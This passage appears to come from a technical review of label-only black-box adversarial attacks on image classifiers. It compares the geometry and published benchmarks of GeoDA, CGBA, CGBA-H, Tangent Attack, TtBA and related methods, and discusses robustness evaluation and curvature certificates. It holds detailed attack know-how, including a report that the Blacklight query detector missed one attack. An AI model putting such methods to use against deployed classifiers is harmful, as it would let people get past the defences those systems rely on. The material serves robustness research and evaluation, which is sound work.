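The theorems also assume that colour values can change by any amount, but ordinary image files round away the tiny changes that some of the proofs depend on. Rounding also alters the final perturbation. GeoDA's median ℓ2 perturbation after 20,000 queries has length 1.06, or about 0.7 levels per colour value. If these changes are normally distributed, rounding keeps almost all of the movement towards the boundary but increases the length to about 1.15. It removes a third of the movement from a perturbation of length 0.46 and nearly all of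 it from one of length 0.15.

An attack can still work when its theorem does not apply. Chen and colleagues used HopSkipJump to attack a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. The classifier first turned every pixel of a handwritten digit black or white, and its boundary is not smooth and has no gradient. With the black-and-white threshold at 0.1, about 96 per cent of the adversarial examples were within an ℓ2 distance of 3 from the original images after 1,000 queries. With the threshold at 0.5, the attack needed 3,000 queries to reach a median distance of 3.

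Finally, most of the proofs assume that the attacker has a point exactly on the boundary. OPT's theorem does include the binary search error, and Chen and colleagues choose the size of their displacements to allow for it, but both analyses assume that the search finds the right crossing. OPT first checks points at regular intervals along a new ray until the label changes, so it can step over an adversarial region narrower than the interval. The measured distance is then too long by the gap to the next region, and more binary search steps cannot correct this error.

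## Attacks that search along arcs and allow for curvature

In each round, GeoDA searches from the image along a single line in the direction of the latest estimated normal ŵ. It does not use the direction to the current boundary point, which reflects what the attacker learned in earlier rounds. The new perturbation can be longer than the old one if the estimate is poor, and the line can miss the adversarial region if that region is narrow.

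Several later attacks instead search for the boundary along a half circle in a plane that contains the image, the current boundary point and one further direction.

### The half circle

The half circle's diameter is the segment from the image to the current boundary point, so lines from any other point on the half circle to the two ends of the diameter meet at a right angle. If the boundary is flat, it intersects the plane in a straight line through the current boundary point. Where the half circle crosses this line again, the segment from the image to the crossing is perpendicular to the line, so the crossing is the boundary point in the plane nearest to the image.

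In the earlier two-dimensional example, the image was at the origin, the boundary was 3a + 4b = 10, and the attacker had found the boundary point (2, 1). The circle has its centre at (1, 0.5) and a radius of 1.118. It crosses the boundary again at (1.2, 1.6), which is the boundary point nearest the image, at a distance of 2. A straight search along the four-query estimate of the normal would reach the boundary at a distance of 2.02. The half circle finds the nearest point exactly because it uses ŵ only to choose the plane and the side on which to search.

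If D is the current distance, a point on the half circle at an angle ψ from the current direction is D cos ψ from the image, so the perturbation gets shorter as ψ increases. One end of the half circle is adversarial and the other is the image, so the label must change somewhere between them, however the boundary bends.

SurFree, which Maho, Furon and Le Merrer introduced in 2021, searches along half circles without estimating the normal, so it can use its whole query budget to try planes. As Sun describes it, the attacker chooses each plane by picking a random direction perpendicular to the current one. The method assumes a flat boundary.

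CGBA (Curvature-aware Geometric Black-box Attack) keeps the half circle but uses the estimated normal to choose the plane. Reza and colleagues first test points at 45, 67.5 and 78.75 degrees from the current direction, and so on towards the image, until one has the original label. They then repeatedly halve the angle between that point and the current boundary point.

#### What CGBA guarantees

CGBA's distance never increases, because D cos ψ is never greater than D. This holds for any boundary curvature and any error in ŵ, a guarantee that GeoDA lacks.

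Although the distance never increases, it can still stop above the minimum. If ŵ is so wrong that the half circle leaves the adversarial region immediately, the search can return the old boundary point and waste the batch of queries. The attack also stops at local minima. In the earlier example of an image between two flat boundaries, 1 and 1.5 units away, suppose the attacker has reached the nearest point of the farther one. The path from the image already meets that boundary at a right angle, so no half circle through the point leads to a closer part of it, and CGBA would stay at 1.5, as GeoDA does.

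### Tangent Attack

Tangent Attack, introduced in *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2021), also works in the plane through the image, the boundary point and the estimated normal ŵ, but it modifies HopSkipJump's step instead of searching along a half circle. HopSkipJump moves a distance R from the boundary point along ŵ, then uses binary search to return towards the image. Tangent Attack keeps the step length R but chooses a better direction.

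They imagine a hemisphere of radius R around the boundary point, on the adversarial side, and the attacker could search back towards the image from any point on it. Their Theorem 1 shows that on a flat boundary with a known normal, the best starting point is one where the line from the image is tangent to the hemisphere. This point lies in the plane of the image, the boundary point and the normal, so a short formula gives its position without extra queries.

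For example, suppose the image is 1 unit from a flat boundary and the current boundary point is 3 units to the side, so it is 3.16 units from the image. With R = 1 and the exact normal, HopSkipJump's step shortens the perturbation to 1.80, and the tangent step shortens it to 1.67. A half-circle search finds the minimum of 1. The tangent step gets closer to the minimum as R approaches 3, but a large hemisphere is more likely to leave the adversarial region. The tangent attack starts with R = D/√t in round t and halves R until the tangent point is adversarial.

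A second version of the attack is meant for curved boundaries. It replaces the hemisphere with a taller half-ellipsoid, which moves the tangent point farther into the adversarial region. The height is 1.1 times the half-width for ImageNet and 1.5 times for CIFAR-10. These ratios are fixed, so the attacker does not measure the curvature.

With 1,000 queries per image on four ImageNet networks, the original version shortened targeted perturbations by 8 to 16 per cent compared with HopSkipJump. For non-targeted attacks with 10,000 queries, the difference was never much more than 2 per cent, and the tangent step did slightly worse on ResNet-101.

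Ma and colleagues found that the hemisphere generally worked better for targeted attacks and the ellipsoid for non-targeted ones. They infer that the boundary is locally smoother in targeted attacks, which contradicts the measurements of Reza and colleagues and of Sun. The inference is weak because, with 10,000 queries, the two versions differed by less than 2.5 per cent on every ImageNet network, and on Inception-v4 the ellipsoid was better for targeted attacks too.

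They also attribute the ellipsoid's advantage on adversarially trained networks to more sharply curved boundaries. However, Sun and Paiton and colleagues measured flatter boundaries in these networks, and small differences between attacks are a poor way to measure curvature.

### Why every batch counts in CGBA

On a flat boundary, CGBA combines each new estimate of the normal, ŵ, with information from earlier steps. Suppose P is the boundary point nearest the original image. The current boundary point is 4 units from P, and a straight search along ŵ would reach a boundary point 3 units from P. Because the errors in ŵ are new and random, the directions from P to these two points are almost perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

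The search plane cuts the boundary along the line through the two points. Together with P, they form a right-angled triangle, and the half-circle search finds the point where a perpendicular from P meets the longest side. This point is h units from P, where

1/h² = 1/4² + 1/3².

The new boundary point is therefore 2.4 units from P, closer than either of the other two. If r = 1, GeoDA would end 3.16 units from the image and CGBA 2.60. If ŵ were worse and led to a point 6 units from P, GeoDA would end 6.08 units from the image, farther than the current 4.12, while CGBA would still improve to 3.48.

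A direction at an angle α to the normal reaches the boundary r tan α from P. Multiplying the equation by r² therefore gives

cot² α(new) = cot² α(old) + cot² φ,

where φ is the angle between ŵ and the true normal. The squared cotangents add. From the earlier formula for the expected angle, a batch of N queries in a subspace of m dimensions has cot² φ ≈ 2N/(πm). Adding the batches gives the same result as one estimate made with all the queries, so CGBA can use many small batches without losing information.

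CGBA uses small batches of queries. Round t uses 30√t queries, so a budget of 20,000 allows about 100 rounds, and the last round uses only about 300. A straight search along the normal direction estimated from that batch alone would cross a flat boundary at about 7 times the minimal distance within the subspace. With all the batches included, the predicted distance is about 1.3 times the minimum.

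GeoDA's final direction depends only on its last batch of about 5,820 queries, although the earlier ones helped choose where to sample. Reza and colleagues compared the two attacks on a ResNet-50, with 1,000 images and different low-frequency subspaces:

| Attack | Subspace dimensions | Queries that determine the final direction | Predicted distance (minimum within subspace = 1) | Reported median ℓ2 distance |
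|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoDA | 5,600 | 5,820 | 1.6 | 2.20 |
| CGBA | 9,408 | 20,000 | 1.3 | 0.59 |

The calculation ignores the queries spent searching for the boundary, roughly 15 per round for CGBA. Including them hardly changes the result.

The same calculation helps evaluate SurFree. While the current direction is still far from the normal, searching a random plane adds 1/m on average to the squared cotangent. Estimating the normal adds the same amount with about 1.6 queries. Searching a half circle takes more than two, so estimating the normal should use the queries better. Reza and colleagues draw the same conclusion from CGBA's shorter perturbations.

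### What flatness does not explain

The calculation for a flat boundary, which ignores differences between the subspaces, predicts that GeoDA's perturbations will be about 1.2 times as long as CGBA's. The reported ratio is 3.7.

GeoDA's smaller subspace probably does not explain the difference. Reza and colleagues ran CGBA on 100 images with several subspaces. CGBA's median distance after 10,000 queries was 1.05 in a subspace of about 2,350 dimensions, fewer than half as many as GeoDA's. In their main test, GeoDA's median distance was 2.71 after the same number of queries.

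The way they ran GeoDA may matter more. For the subspace version on a ResNet-50, Rahmati and colleagues reported a median of 1.01 after 20,000 queries, less than half the 2.20 in the comparison. The two papers' figures are close at 1,000 queries, 8.16 and 8.41, so a different pixel scale is unlikely to be the cause. With the figure from GeoDA's own paper, the ratio falls to 1.7, still above the prediction.

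CGBA's results also differ from the calculation for a flat boundary, which predicts that better estimates of the single fixed normal should shorten the perturbations by a factor of about 3 between 1,000 and 20,000 queries. The median perturbation fell by a factor of 10 on the ResNet-50, from 6.03 to 0.59, and by a factor of 8 on VGG16. The part of the boundary that the attacker samples early on therefore seems to have a different normal from the part sampled near the end.

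A single-round test supports the same conclusion. For 1,000 images, Reza and colleagues estimated the normal at the first boundary point, then compared a straight search with a half-circle search. The half circle gave much shorter perturbations, whether they used a few queries or 500 to estimate the normal. On a flat boundary, the two searches should have performed almost equally, because the first direction is random and including it is equivalent to only about 1.6 queries. The half circle's advantage in the first round therefore probably comes from how it handles a curved boundary, and accumulation adds to this advantage in later rounds.

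### When the boundary bulges towards the image

Reza and colleagues also compare the two searches on a parabola that bulges towards the image, in a plane with an exactly known normal. The parabola is

y = x²/(4p) + h,

with the image at the origin and the nearest boundary point at a distance of h. A smaller p gives a sharper bend, and at the nearest point κr = h/(2p).

In the extreme case, the line from the image is tangent to the boundary at the current point. If this line rises at 45 degrees from the x-axis, then κr = 0.5 and the current distance is 2.83h. A straight search along the normal reaches the mirror-image point, also at 2.83h, and the next search returns to the first point. The half circle finds a point at 1.12h. For steeper lines, the straight search misses the parabola. At 60 degrees, where κr = 1.5, the half circle still shortens the perturbation from 2.31h to 1.35h.

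The half circle crosses the parabola where

x⁴/(16p²) + x² − 2hx cot δ − h² = 0,

with δ the angle of the line to the current point. The left side is negative at x = 0 and positive far out on both sides, so there is always one solution on each side. One is the current point and the other is the new one. Reza and colleagues print the last term as +h² instead of −h². With the wrong sign, their 45-degree equation has no real solution, but the numbers they report satisfy the correct equation.

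A similar calculation for a circle gives the convergence rate of the half-circle search. Close to the nearest point of a bulge, each round with an exact normal multiplies the angular error by κr/(2 + κr) and reverses its sign. The straight search multiplies the error by κr, so when κr = 2 it doubles the error, while the half-circle search halves it. Because κr/(2 + κr) is below 1 for any bulge, the half-circle search does not need the condition κr < 1 to converge within a single plane. This result applies only to starts near the nearest point, and local minima remain a problem.

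#### CGBA-H for narrow regions

Searching along a half circle can still be inefficient when the adversarial region is narrow, as it often is in targeted attacks on ImageNet. The search may cross the whole region and stop on its far side, where the boundary is not much closer to the image. CGBA-H, a variant for such cases, looks for a point inside the region instead.

Let θ be the angle between ŵ and the current direction. Reza and colleagues test points on the half circle at angles θ/2, θ/4, θ/8 and so on from the current direction, until they find one with the target label. They then search along the straight line from that point towards the image. The point on the half circle is no farther from the image than the current boundary point, and the line search shortens the distance further, so CGBA-H keeps the guarantee that the distance never increases.

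The table compares one round of each search when the normal is exact. The flat boundary is the one from the Tangent Attack example. The ball has radius 1, and the attack starts at the edge of its visible side.

| Boundary | Minimum | Start | Straight search | CGBA | CGBA-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 | 3.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| Adversarial ball, κr = 2 | 2 | 2.83 | misses | 2.31 | 2.01 |

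CGBA-H does not find the exact answer on a flat boundary, as CGBA does, but it finds a better one on a sharp bulge. The experiments show the same tradeoff. In targeted attacks on the ResNet-50, the median distance started at about 85 and, after 1,000 queries, was 78.99 for CGBA and 56.01 for CGBA-H. In non-targeted attacks, CGBA was slightly better after 20,000 queries, at 0.59 against 0.62.

CGBA-H's advantage over CGBA also shrinks during a targeted attack, because the boundary looks flatter from the image as the distance between them falls. On PreActResNet-18, a CIFAR-10 network, the median targeted perturbation was 2.01 for CGBA and 1.26 for CGBA-H after 1,000 queries, but 0.291 and 0.296 after 10,000. Reza and colleagues suggest that target regions are wider on CIFAR-10 because it has only ten classes. On ImageNet, CGBA-H was still ahead after 20,000 queries.

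A better starting point helps for the same reason. Reza and colleagues try 50 images of the target class instead of one. They query each new direction once, at the best distance found so far, and run a binary search only if the point has the target label. This shortens the starting distance by more than 30 and uses about 110 extra queries.

### Estimating the curvature during the attack

CGBA and CGBA-H are called "curvature-aware" but don't estimate the curvature. Sun's CDBA (Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack) estimates it with the circle fit described earlier. After a half-circle search, CDBA continues along the path formed by each fitted circle's closest point to the image. If the real boundary is one of those circles, the search ends at the boundary point nearest the image.

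The extra search requires more queries, so Sun first runs the half-circle search roughly, with a tolerance 1,000 times as large as usual. A single query then tests whether the new path is likely to give a shorter perturbation. If not, the attacker finishes the half-circle search.

The path sometimes leads to a local minimum, so Sun uses a step parameter, α, to reduce how far the search turns from the direction of the second boundary point. Setting α = 1 keeps the original path, while α = 0 gives a straight line towards the image, as in CGBA-H.

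Sun tested targeted attacks on a standard ResNet-50 with 100 pairs of ImageNet images. The mean ℓ2 distances were:

| Queries | CGBA | CGBA-H | CDBA, α = 1 | CDBA, α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 96.93 | 82.78 | 81.72 | 82.25 |
| 500 | 94.11 | 74.13 | 73.86 | 73.85 |
| 750 | 91.63 | 68.60 | 68.37 | 67.69 |
| 1,000 | 89.05 | 63.91 | 64.23 | 62.78 |

At 1,000 queries, the best version of CDBA finds perturbations that are less than 2 per cent shorter than those from CGBA-H, and the version that follows the fitted circles exactly does slightly worse than CGBA-H. Sun gives no error bars, so the improvement could be due to chance. Switching from CGBA to CGBA-H, which needs no curvature estimate, shortens the perturbations by 28 per cent.

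The curvature estimate seems to help within a round. On CIFAR-10, without the early test, α = 1 shortened the perturbation more per round than CGBA-H or either of the other values tested. But this comparison doesn't account for the extra queries that a curvature search uses. The ball example suggests another reason for the small gain. CGBA-H already reaches 2.01 there, and a perfectly fitted circle would only reduce that to the minimum of 2.00. Most of the remaining error in a real attack probably comes from a poor choice of plane, which a better curvature estimate within the plane cannot correct.

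TtBA (Two-third Bridge Attack; Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) gets information about the boundary's shape in a different way. It mixes the current direction with the estimated normal, using a weight k that turns the search direction away from the current one as it grows from zero. Binary search then finds k_bridge, the nonzero value of k at which the boundary is as far away as it was in the current direction. The best direction should lie between the current direction and the one at k_bridge.

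Wang and colleagues observed that two thirds of k_bridge gives a nearly optimal result. If the boundary in the search plane is symmetrical about its nearest point, the best direction bisects the angle between the two directions in which the boundary is equally far away. The weight that gives this direction depends on how the two vectors are combined and on the angle between them, so a fixed fraction is only approximate. Because the rule compares distances on both sides of the nearest point, it adapts to the boundary's shape without fitting a circle.

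Liu and colleagues note that TtBA also tests curvature to detect and escape local optima, a problem that the half-circle search leaves unsolved. The abstract of *TtBA* reports better results than earlier attacks on most of the models and datasets tested, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. That comparison covers the whole attack, so it does not show how much the curvature test contributes.

### Half circles in a compressed space

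The attack in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, from May 2026, uses CGBA's search without a curvature estimate but moves it into the space of codes produced by an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a pair of networks, one that compresses an image into a shorter code and one that turns the code back into an image. The attacker estimates the normal and searches along half circles in this space.

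Decoding a modified code would also introduce the autoencoder's own errors. The attacker therefore decodes both the original code z₀ and the modified code z, and adds only their difference to the original image x:

x + G(z) − G(z₀),

where G is the decoder. If the code has not changed, the image stays exactly the same.

The geometric guarantees apply only to the codes. The distance between z and z₀ never increases, but because the decoder is nonlinear, the change in the image can still grow. A boundary that is flat among images can also be curved among codes, and the nearest code may not produce the nearest image.

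The paper claims that adding the difference expands the search from k dimensions, the length of the code, to as many as 2k. Its theorem gives 2k as an upper limit when both codes can vary. In the attack, the original image fixes z₀, so the possible changes still have at most k dimensions. Adding the difference helps by removing reconstruction errors.

The reported gains over CGBA are large, but the CGBA results in the new paper are much worse than those of Reza and colleagues. Both papers attack a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and report the same main settings for CGBA. The table gives median ℓ2 distances for non-targeted attacks:

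| Queries | Latent attack | CGBA in the same paper | CGBA in Reza and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.54 | 19.86 | 6.03 |
| 2,500 | 2.53 | 14.85 | 2.55 |
| 5,000 | 1.99 | 9.42 | 1.44 |
| 10,000 | 1.77 | 5.32 | 0.86 |

Compared with the original CGBA results, the latent attack is ahead at 1,000 queries, level at 2,500 and behind after that. The new paper's own results on ViT, a network with a different architecture, follow the same pattern. The latent attack's median fell from 8.85 at 1,000 queries to 2.88 at 10,000, while CGBA's fell from 10.10 to 1.40. A restricted set of directions would produce this pattern, because it makes the early search easier but leaves out part of the normal.

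The latent attack preserves the image's appearance better by the paper's perceptual measures. One of these, LPIPS, estimates how different two images look. On ViT after 10,000 queries, it was 0.010 for the latent attack and 0.019 for CGBA, although CGBA's perturbations were shorter.

For targeted attacks, the paper adds a version of CGBA-H that searches among the codes, on the grounds that the boundaries in these attacks are sharply curved. It did worse than the plain half-circle search. After 10,000 queries on the ResNet-50, its median distance was 19.85, compared with 11.16 for the half circle. In ordinary image space, CGBA-H did better than the half circle at every query budget Reza and colleagues tested on this architecture. The boundary may be less sharply curved among the codes, but the paper does not measure this.

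The two targeted attacks also start differently. The latent attack begins from the code of a modified target image. If that code does not produce the target label, the attacker adjusts it by gradient descent on a classification loss, which requires a classifier's gradients. A label-only attacker cannot get these from the target model.

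## How the attacks compare and what they show about robustness

The paper that introduced GeoDA reports that it beats HopSkipJump, but Reza and colleagues found the reverse three years later. Both papers compare non-targeted attacks on a ResNet-50 with 20,000 queries per image. Chen and colleagues had already tested HopSkipJump with the same architecture and budget, and got shorter perturbations than either paper reports for GeoDA.

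| Attack | HopSkipJump paper (2019) | GeoDA paper (2020) | CGBA paper (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 2.71 | 5.13 | – |
| HopSkipJump | 0.84 | 1.85 | 1.79 |
| qFool | – | 1.12 | – |
| GeoDA, all directions | – | 1.06 | – |
| GeoDA, subspace | – | 1.01 | 2.20 |
| Tangent Attack | – | – | 1.70 |
| SurFree | – | – | 0.97 |
| CGBA | – | – | 0.59 |

The choice of images probably explains little of the disagreement in median ℓ2 distances. Rahmati and colleagues used 350 images and Reza and colleagues used 1,000, but their medians for HopSkipJump nearly match at both 1,000 queries (14.56 and 13.42) and 20,000 queries. When Reza and colleagues repeated CGBA on 100 images, the medians changed by at most about 12 per cent.

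The remaining possible causes are the settings and the code. GeoDA's two results are close at 1,000 queries and diverge afterwards, and the smaller subspace in the rerun is an unlikely cause, as discussed in the previous section. The CIFAR-10 results in the CGBA paper, where every attack sampled all 3,072 directions, suggest a problem with GeoDA itself or with how it was tuned. After 20,000 queries on PreActResNet-18, the median was 0.135 for CGBA, 0.140 for HopSkipJump and 1.116 for GeoDA.

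If the boundary were flat, GeoDA's last batch of about 5,820 queries should bring it within 1.35 times the minimal distance in so few dimensions. The median minimal distance is at most CGBA's 0.135, so GeoDA should have reached about 0.18. Its actual result was six times as large, which sampling error in the normal cannot explain. Curvature, a distant local minimum or a badly chosen noise scale could explain it, but the published numbers are not enough to distinguish between these causes.

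### How much of the lead comes from the subspace

Reza and colleagues ran HopSkipJump and Tangent Attack in the full image space but restricted CGBA to a low-frequency subspace of 9,408 dimensions. We can estimate how much the subspace helped CGBA from their test of different subspaces. The table combines results from that test with HopSkipJump's main results, so the image samples differ.

| Attack | Directions sampled | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
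|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 150,528 | 13.42 | 2.49 |
| SurFree | 84,672 | 8.93 | 1.62 |
| CGBA | 84,672 | 10.49 | 1.19 |
| CGBA | 9,408 | 5.29 | 0.88 |

With 1,000 queries, most of CGBA's lead over HopSkipJump comes from using a smaller subspace. In the larger subspace, CGBA does worse than SurFree, which never estimates a normal. With 10,000 queries, most of the lead over HopSkipJump remains in the larger subspace, so the half-circle search and the accumulated estimates seem to account for it. SurFree benefits little from a smaller subspace.

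### Targeted attacks

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 64.27 | 34.58 | 7.99 |
| Tangent Attack | 63.09 | 31.94 | 7.87 |
| AHA | 56.55 | 23.04 | 8.23 |
| CGBA | 78.99 | 41.71 | 5.38 |
| CGBA-H | 56.01 | 21.83 | 4.03 |

These are again Reza and colleagues' median ℓ2 distances on the ResNet-50. The AHA attack centres its random samples on the average of its past queries. CGBA starts as the worst of the five attacks and ends as the second best, which is consistent with a boundary that looks flatter as the attacker gets closer.

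All five attacks began from the same randomly chosen target image, about 85 units away. At small query budgets, a better starting image can reduce the distance more than a better attack. Choosing the best of 50 target images, as in the previous section, gives a starting point less than 55 units away, slightly closer than CGBA-H gets in 1,000 queries from a random start. Targeted distances reported for the same method can therefore differ greatly between papers if the starting images were chosen differently.

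### What the survey found

In their survey *Back in Black*, Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues collected the published results of 20 black-box attacks, without rerunning any, and asked which ones are comparable. They classified each paper's definition of success by whether it requires a wrong label, a fixed query budget and a limit on the size of the perturbation. An attack with a 100 per cent success rate and no size limit may be weaker than one with a 92 per cent success rate and a strict limit.

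They criticise the GeoDA and qFool papers for reporting only median distances, which show neither the share of images misclassified nor the average distortion. The missing misclassification rate matters less for these attacks, because the attacker starts with a misclassified image and keeps one throughout. The missing average is more serious. For example, if nine images need a perturbation of 2 and the tenth needs 80, the median is 2 but the mean is 9.8.

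Among label-only attacks on ImageNet, the survey highlights SurFree for ℓ2 and RayS for non-targeted ℓ∞. SurFree reached 90 per cent success after 500 queries on a ResNet-18, and RayS reached 98.9 per cent on Inception v3 after an average of 748 queries. RayS changes every colour value by the same amount and searches for which to raise and which to lower. The survey lists the SurFree result under targeted attacks, but Reza and colleagues describe SurFree as non-targeted only, so that listing is probably wrong.

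### Transformers and newer attacks

In December 2025, Xu and colleagues compared ARS-OPT with 13 earlier attacks on the convolutional network Inception-v4 and a Swin Transformer. PARS-OPT, their variant of ARS-OPT, also uses gradients from other networks, called surrogates. The table gives mean ℓ2 distances for some of the non-targeted attacks.

| Attack | Subspace | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 | Swin, 2,000 | Swin, 10,000 |
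|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | no | 44.53 | 11.65 | 45.86 | 10.64 |
| GeoDA | no | 20.12 | 9.69 | 36.92 | 19.12 |
| SurFree | no | 38.48 | 13.82 | 34.28 | 13.06 |
| QEBA | yes | 16.54 | 3.66 | 31.11 | 7.02 |
| CGBA-H | yes | 15.12 | 4.10 | 29.24 | 7.81 |
| ARS-OPT | yes | 25.02 | 3.92 | 23.04 | 3.99 |
| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | no | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.73 | 3.23 |

The subspace again seems to account for much of the difference. At 10,000 queries, the three attacks in the table that use a subspace beat HopSkipJump, GeoDA and SurFree on both networks. But a subspace does not guarantee a good result, since AHA also uses one and reached only 17.02 on the Swin Transformer. Xu and colleagues ran GeoDA and SurFree without the subspace both normally use, so the table understates their performance. It also leaves out TtBA and the plain version of CGBA, which did slightly better than CGBA-H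 at large non-targeted budgets in the earlier tests.

The two papers also disagree about targeted attacks. After 20,000 queries, Reza and colleagues found CGBA-H well ahead of AHA on all four of their ImageNet networks. On Inception-v4, Xu and colleagues found AHA ahead, with a mean of 8.12 against 11.56 for CGBA-H. Both results could be right, because a few images on which CGBA-H fails badly would raise its mean without changing its median. On the Swin Transformer, CGBA-H was ahead of AHA, at 10.83 against 13.72, but ARS-OPT with a subspace did better than both, at 3.79.

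Surrogates helped most against CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. After 10,000 queries in non-targeted attacks, the mean distance was 35.71 for Sign-OPT, 24.02 for ARS-OPT and 8.38 for PARS-OPT with two surrogates. An attacker relying on queries alone would have judged CLIP far more robust.

For ℓ∞, attacks that search over signs have largely replaced geometric ones. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues named ADBA, which compares pairs of sign patterns, as the best earlier non-targeted method and reported higher success rates for their own method, especially at low budgets. For targeted ℓ∞ attacks, *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest success rate of six attacks at 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 queries on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

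GuidedRay mainly searches for any direction that reaches the target class. Yuan and colleagues used the signs of the difference between an image and a randomly chosen example of the target class as a direction, then checked 200 points along it. The path reached the target class for 39 per cent of images on CIFAR-10 but only 10 per cent on ImageNet. When the example came from some other class, the ImageNet figure was 0.5 per cent. This supports the view that target regions are narrow on ImageNet and wider on CIFAR-10.

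| Goal and norm | Budget | Best published result |
|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted ℓ2 | 1,000 | CGBA-H in the 2023 tests on ImageNet |
| Non-targeted ℓ2 | 10,000 to 20,000 | CGBA in the 2023 tests; ARS-OPT or QEBA in the 2025 tests |
| Non-targeted ℓ2 with surrogates | 2,000 to 10,000 | PARS-OPT |
| Targeted ℓ2 | 20,000 | CGBA-H in the 2023 tests; ARS-OPT in the 2025 tests |
| Non-targeted ℓ∞ | Low | The sign search of Liu and colleagues |
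| Targeted ℓ∞ | 500 to 5,000 | GuidedRay |

Almost every entry comes from the paper that introduced the winning attack, so the ranking needs independent tests. GeoDA still has the practical advantage that an attacker can send more of its queries in parallel, because it spreads 20,000 queries over only 14 rounds, compared with 42 for HopSkipJump and 800 for the Boundary Attack.

### Robust models

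The same attacks tend to lead on robust models. Reza and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50, using 200 images for each attack goal, and found that CGBA and CGBA-H outperformed the older attacks. They suggest that adversarial training flattens the boundary and that CGBA exploits this flatness. But CGBA also leads on ordinary networks, so to support this explanation, its relative lead would have to be larger on the robust network. That is hard to check precisely because they show these results only as curves.

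Xu and colleagues report that their attacks did best against adversarial training and against MIMIR, another method for training robust models. PARS-OPT used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as its surrogate, so the attacker already had a robust network to work from. Yuan and colleagues also get the best results at all four budgets against adversarial training and TRADES, which penalises changes in the network's output near each training image.

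These defences move the boundary away from the image, while others interfere with the labels the attacker receives. Blacklight looks for groups of very similar queries, which an attacker sends when estimating a normal at one boundary point. If a service stops answering such queries, the attacker loses those labels but the boundary stays where it was. Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight detected none of their attacks, so a large distance measured for a geometric attack behind such a filter would be little evidence of the network's robustness.

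### Why a large distance may mean a weak attack

The distance an attack finds is only an upper bound on the minimal distance r. A large value can mean that the boundary is far away or that the attack missed a closer part of it.

How robust the Swin Transformer looks compared with Inception-v4 depends on the attack. Under GeoDA, it looks about twice as robust, with an ℓ2 distance of 19.12 against 9.69 in the results above. Under HopSkipJump it looks slightly less robust, and under ARS-OPT with a subspace the two models are almost equal. The Inception-v4 images are larger, which increases the ℓ2 distance by about a third for the same change per colour value. The mean minimal distance on the Swin Transformer is at most 3.23, so most of GeoDA's 19.12 is due to the attack's failure to find smaller perturbations.

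The query budget can also change which model looks more robust. In the targeted CGBA-H tests, the median perturbation after 1,000 queries is 42.52 for a vision transformer (ViT) and 56.01 for the ResNet-50, so the ViT looks easier to attack. After 20,000 queries the medians are 4.83 and 4.03, and the ViT looks harder to attack. An evaluator should run several attacks and keep the shortest perturbation found for each image, which gives the tightest available upper bound on the minimal perturbation.

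White-box attacks could show how far label-only attacks still are from the minimum, but the GeoDA paper's figures are hard to use for this. The paper lists a median ℓ2 distance of 0.026 for DeepFool, about 39 times smaller than GeoDA's best. DeepFool's own paper reports perturbations of 0.19 per cent of the image's ℓ2 norm on GoogLeNet, or about 0.37 for a typical photograph with pixel values from 0 to 1, so the 0.026 may be on another scale. If it were a squared distance, the actual distance would be 0.16, which is also the value of r that the flat-boundary formula gives when GeoDA reaches 1.06. This match may be a coincidence, since GeoDA's results do not follow the formula closely.

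### Lower bounds from curvature

A robustness certificate is a lower bound on r, a distance within which no perturbation changes the label. Curvature gives one way to compute it. Let F be the score gap between the image's class and a rival, and g the length of its gradient, both measured at the image. Suppose that no second derivative of F, in any direction at any point, is larger in size than K. Then the lower limit behind CURE also applies to the score gap, and F cannot fall to zero before the distance

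(g/K) · (√(1 + 2KF/g²) − 1).

The same limit on K also guarantees that a step straight down the gradient will succeed by the distance

(g/K) · (1 − √(1 − 2KF/g²)),

provided that 2KF ≤ g². With F = g = 1, the two bounds are:

| K | No crossing before | Crossing guaranteed by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.62 | no guarantee |
| 100 | 0.13 | no guarantee |

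The bounds meet when the score gap is linear, and the interval between them widens with K.

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, get a stronger certificate by convex optimisation. The idea is to minimise

½‖x − x₀‖² + ηF(x)

over all images x, where x₀ is the original and η is a positive number. At any boundary point F is zero, so the expression equals half the squared distance. Its minimum therefore cannot exceed r²/2, which gives a lower bound on r. If ηK is below 1, the expression is convex and a computer can reliably find the minimum.

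If the minimum happens to lie on the boundary, that point is the nearest boundary point and the certificate is exact. This is possible when

Kr/‖∇F‖ < 1,

with the gradient measured at the nearest point. The ratio K/‖∇F‖ is at least as large as every principal curvature there, so this is a stricter relative of GeoDA's condition κr < 1. It also helps with local minima. If an attack stops where its path meets the boundary at a right angle, and the condition holds with that distance in place of r, then no part of the boundary with that rival is closer. The defender can repeat the check for each rival class. A label-only attacker cannot, because it requires the weights.

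The main practical weakness is K, which has to cover the sharpest bend in the score anywhere, including bends along the normal that leave the boundary flat. A bound computed from the weights usually grows quickly with depth. A finite K also requires smooth activation functions, which rules out ordinary ReLU networks. Singla and Feizi tested networks of two to four layers on handwritten digits. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) computes the bound layer by layer to make it more scalable, and tests it on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

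Both papers also penalise the curvature bound during training, which brings the certificate closer to the distances that attacks find. Neither gives a lower bound for the ImageNet networks in the tables above, so the attacks' distances there have nothing to be compared with. An evaluator who finds a median distance of 0.59 on a ResNet-50 knows that the median r is at most 0.59, but not how much smaller it is.
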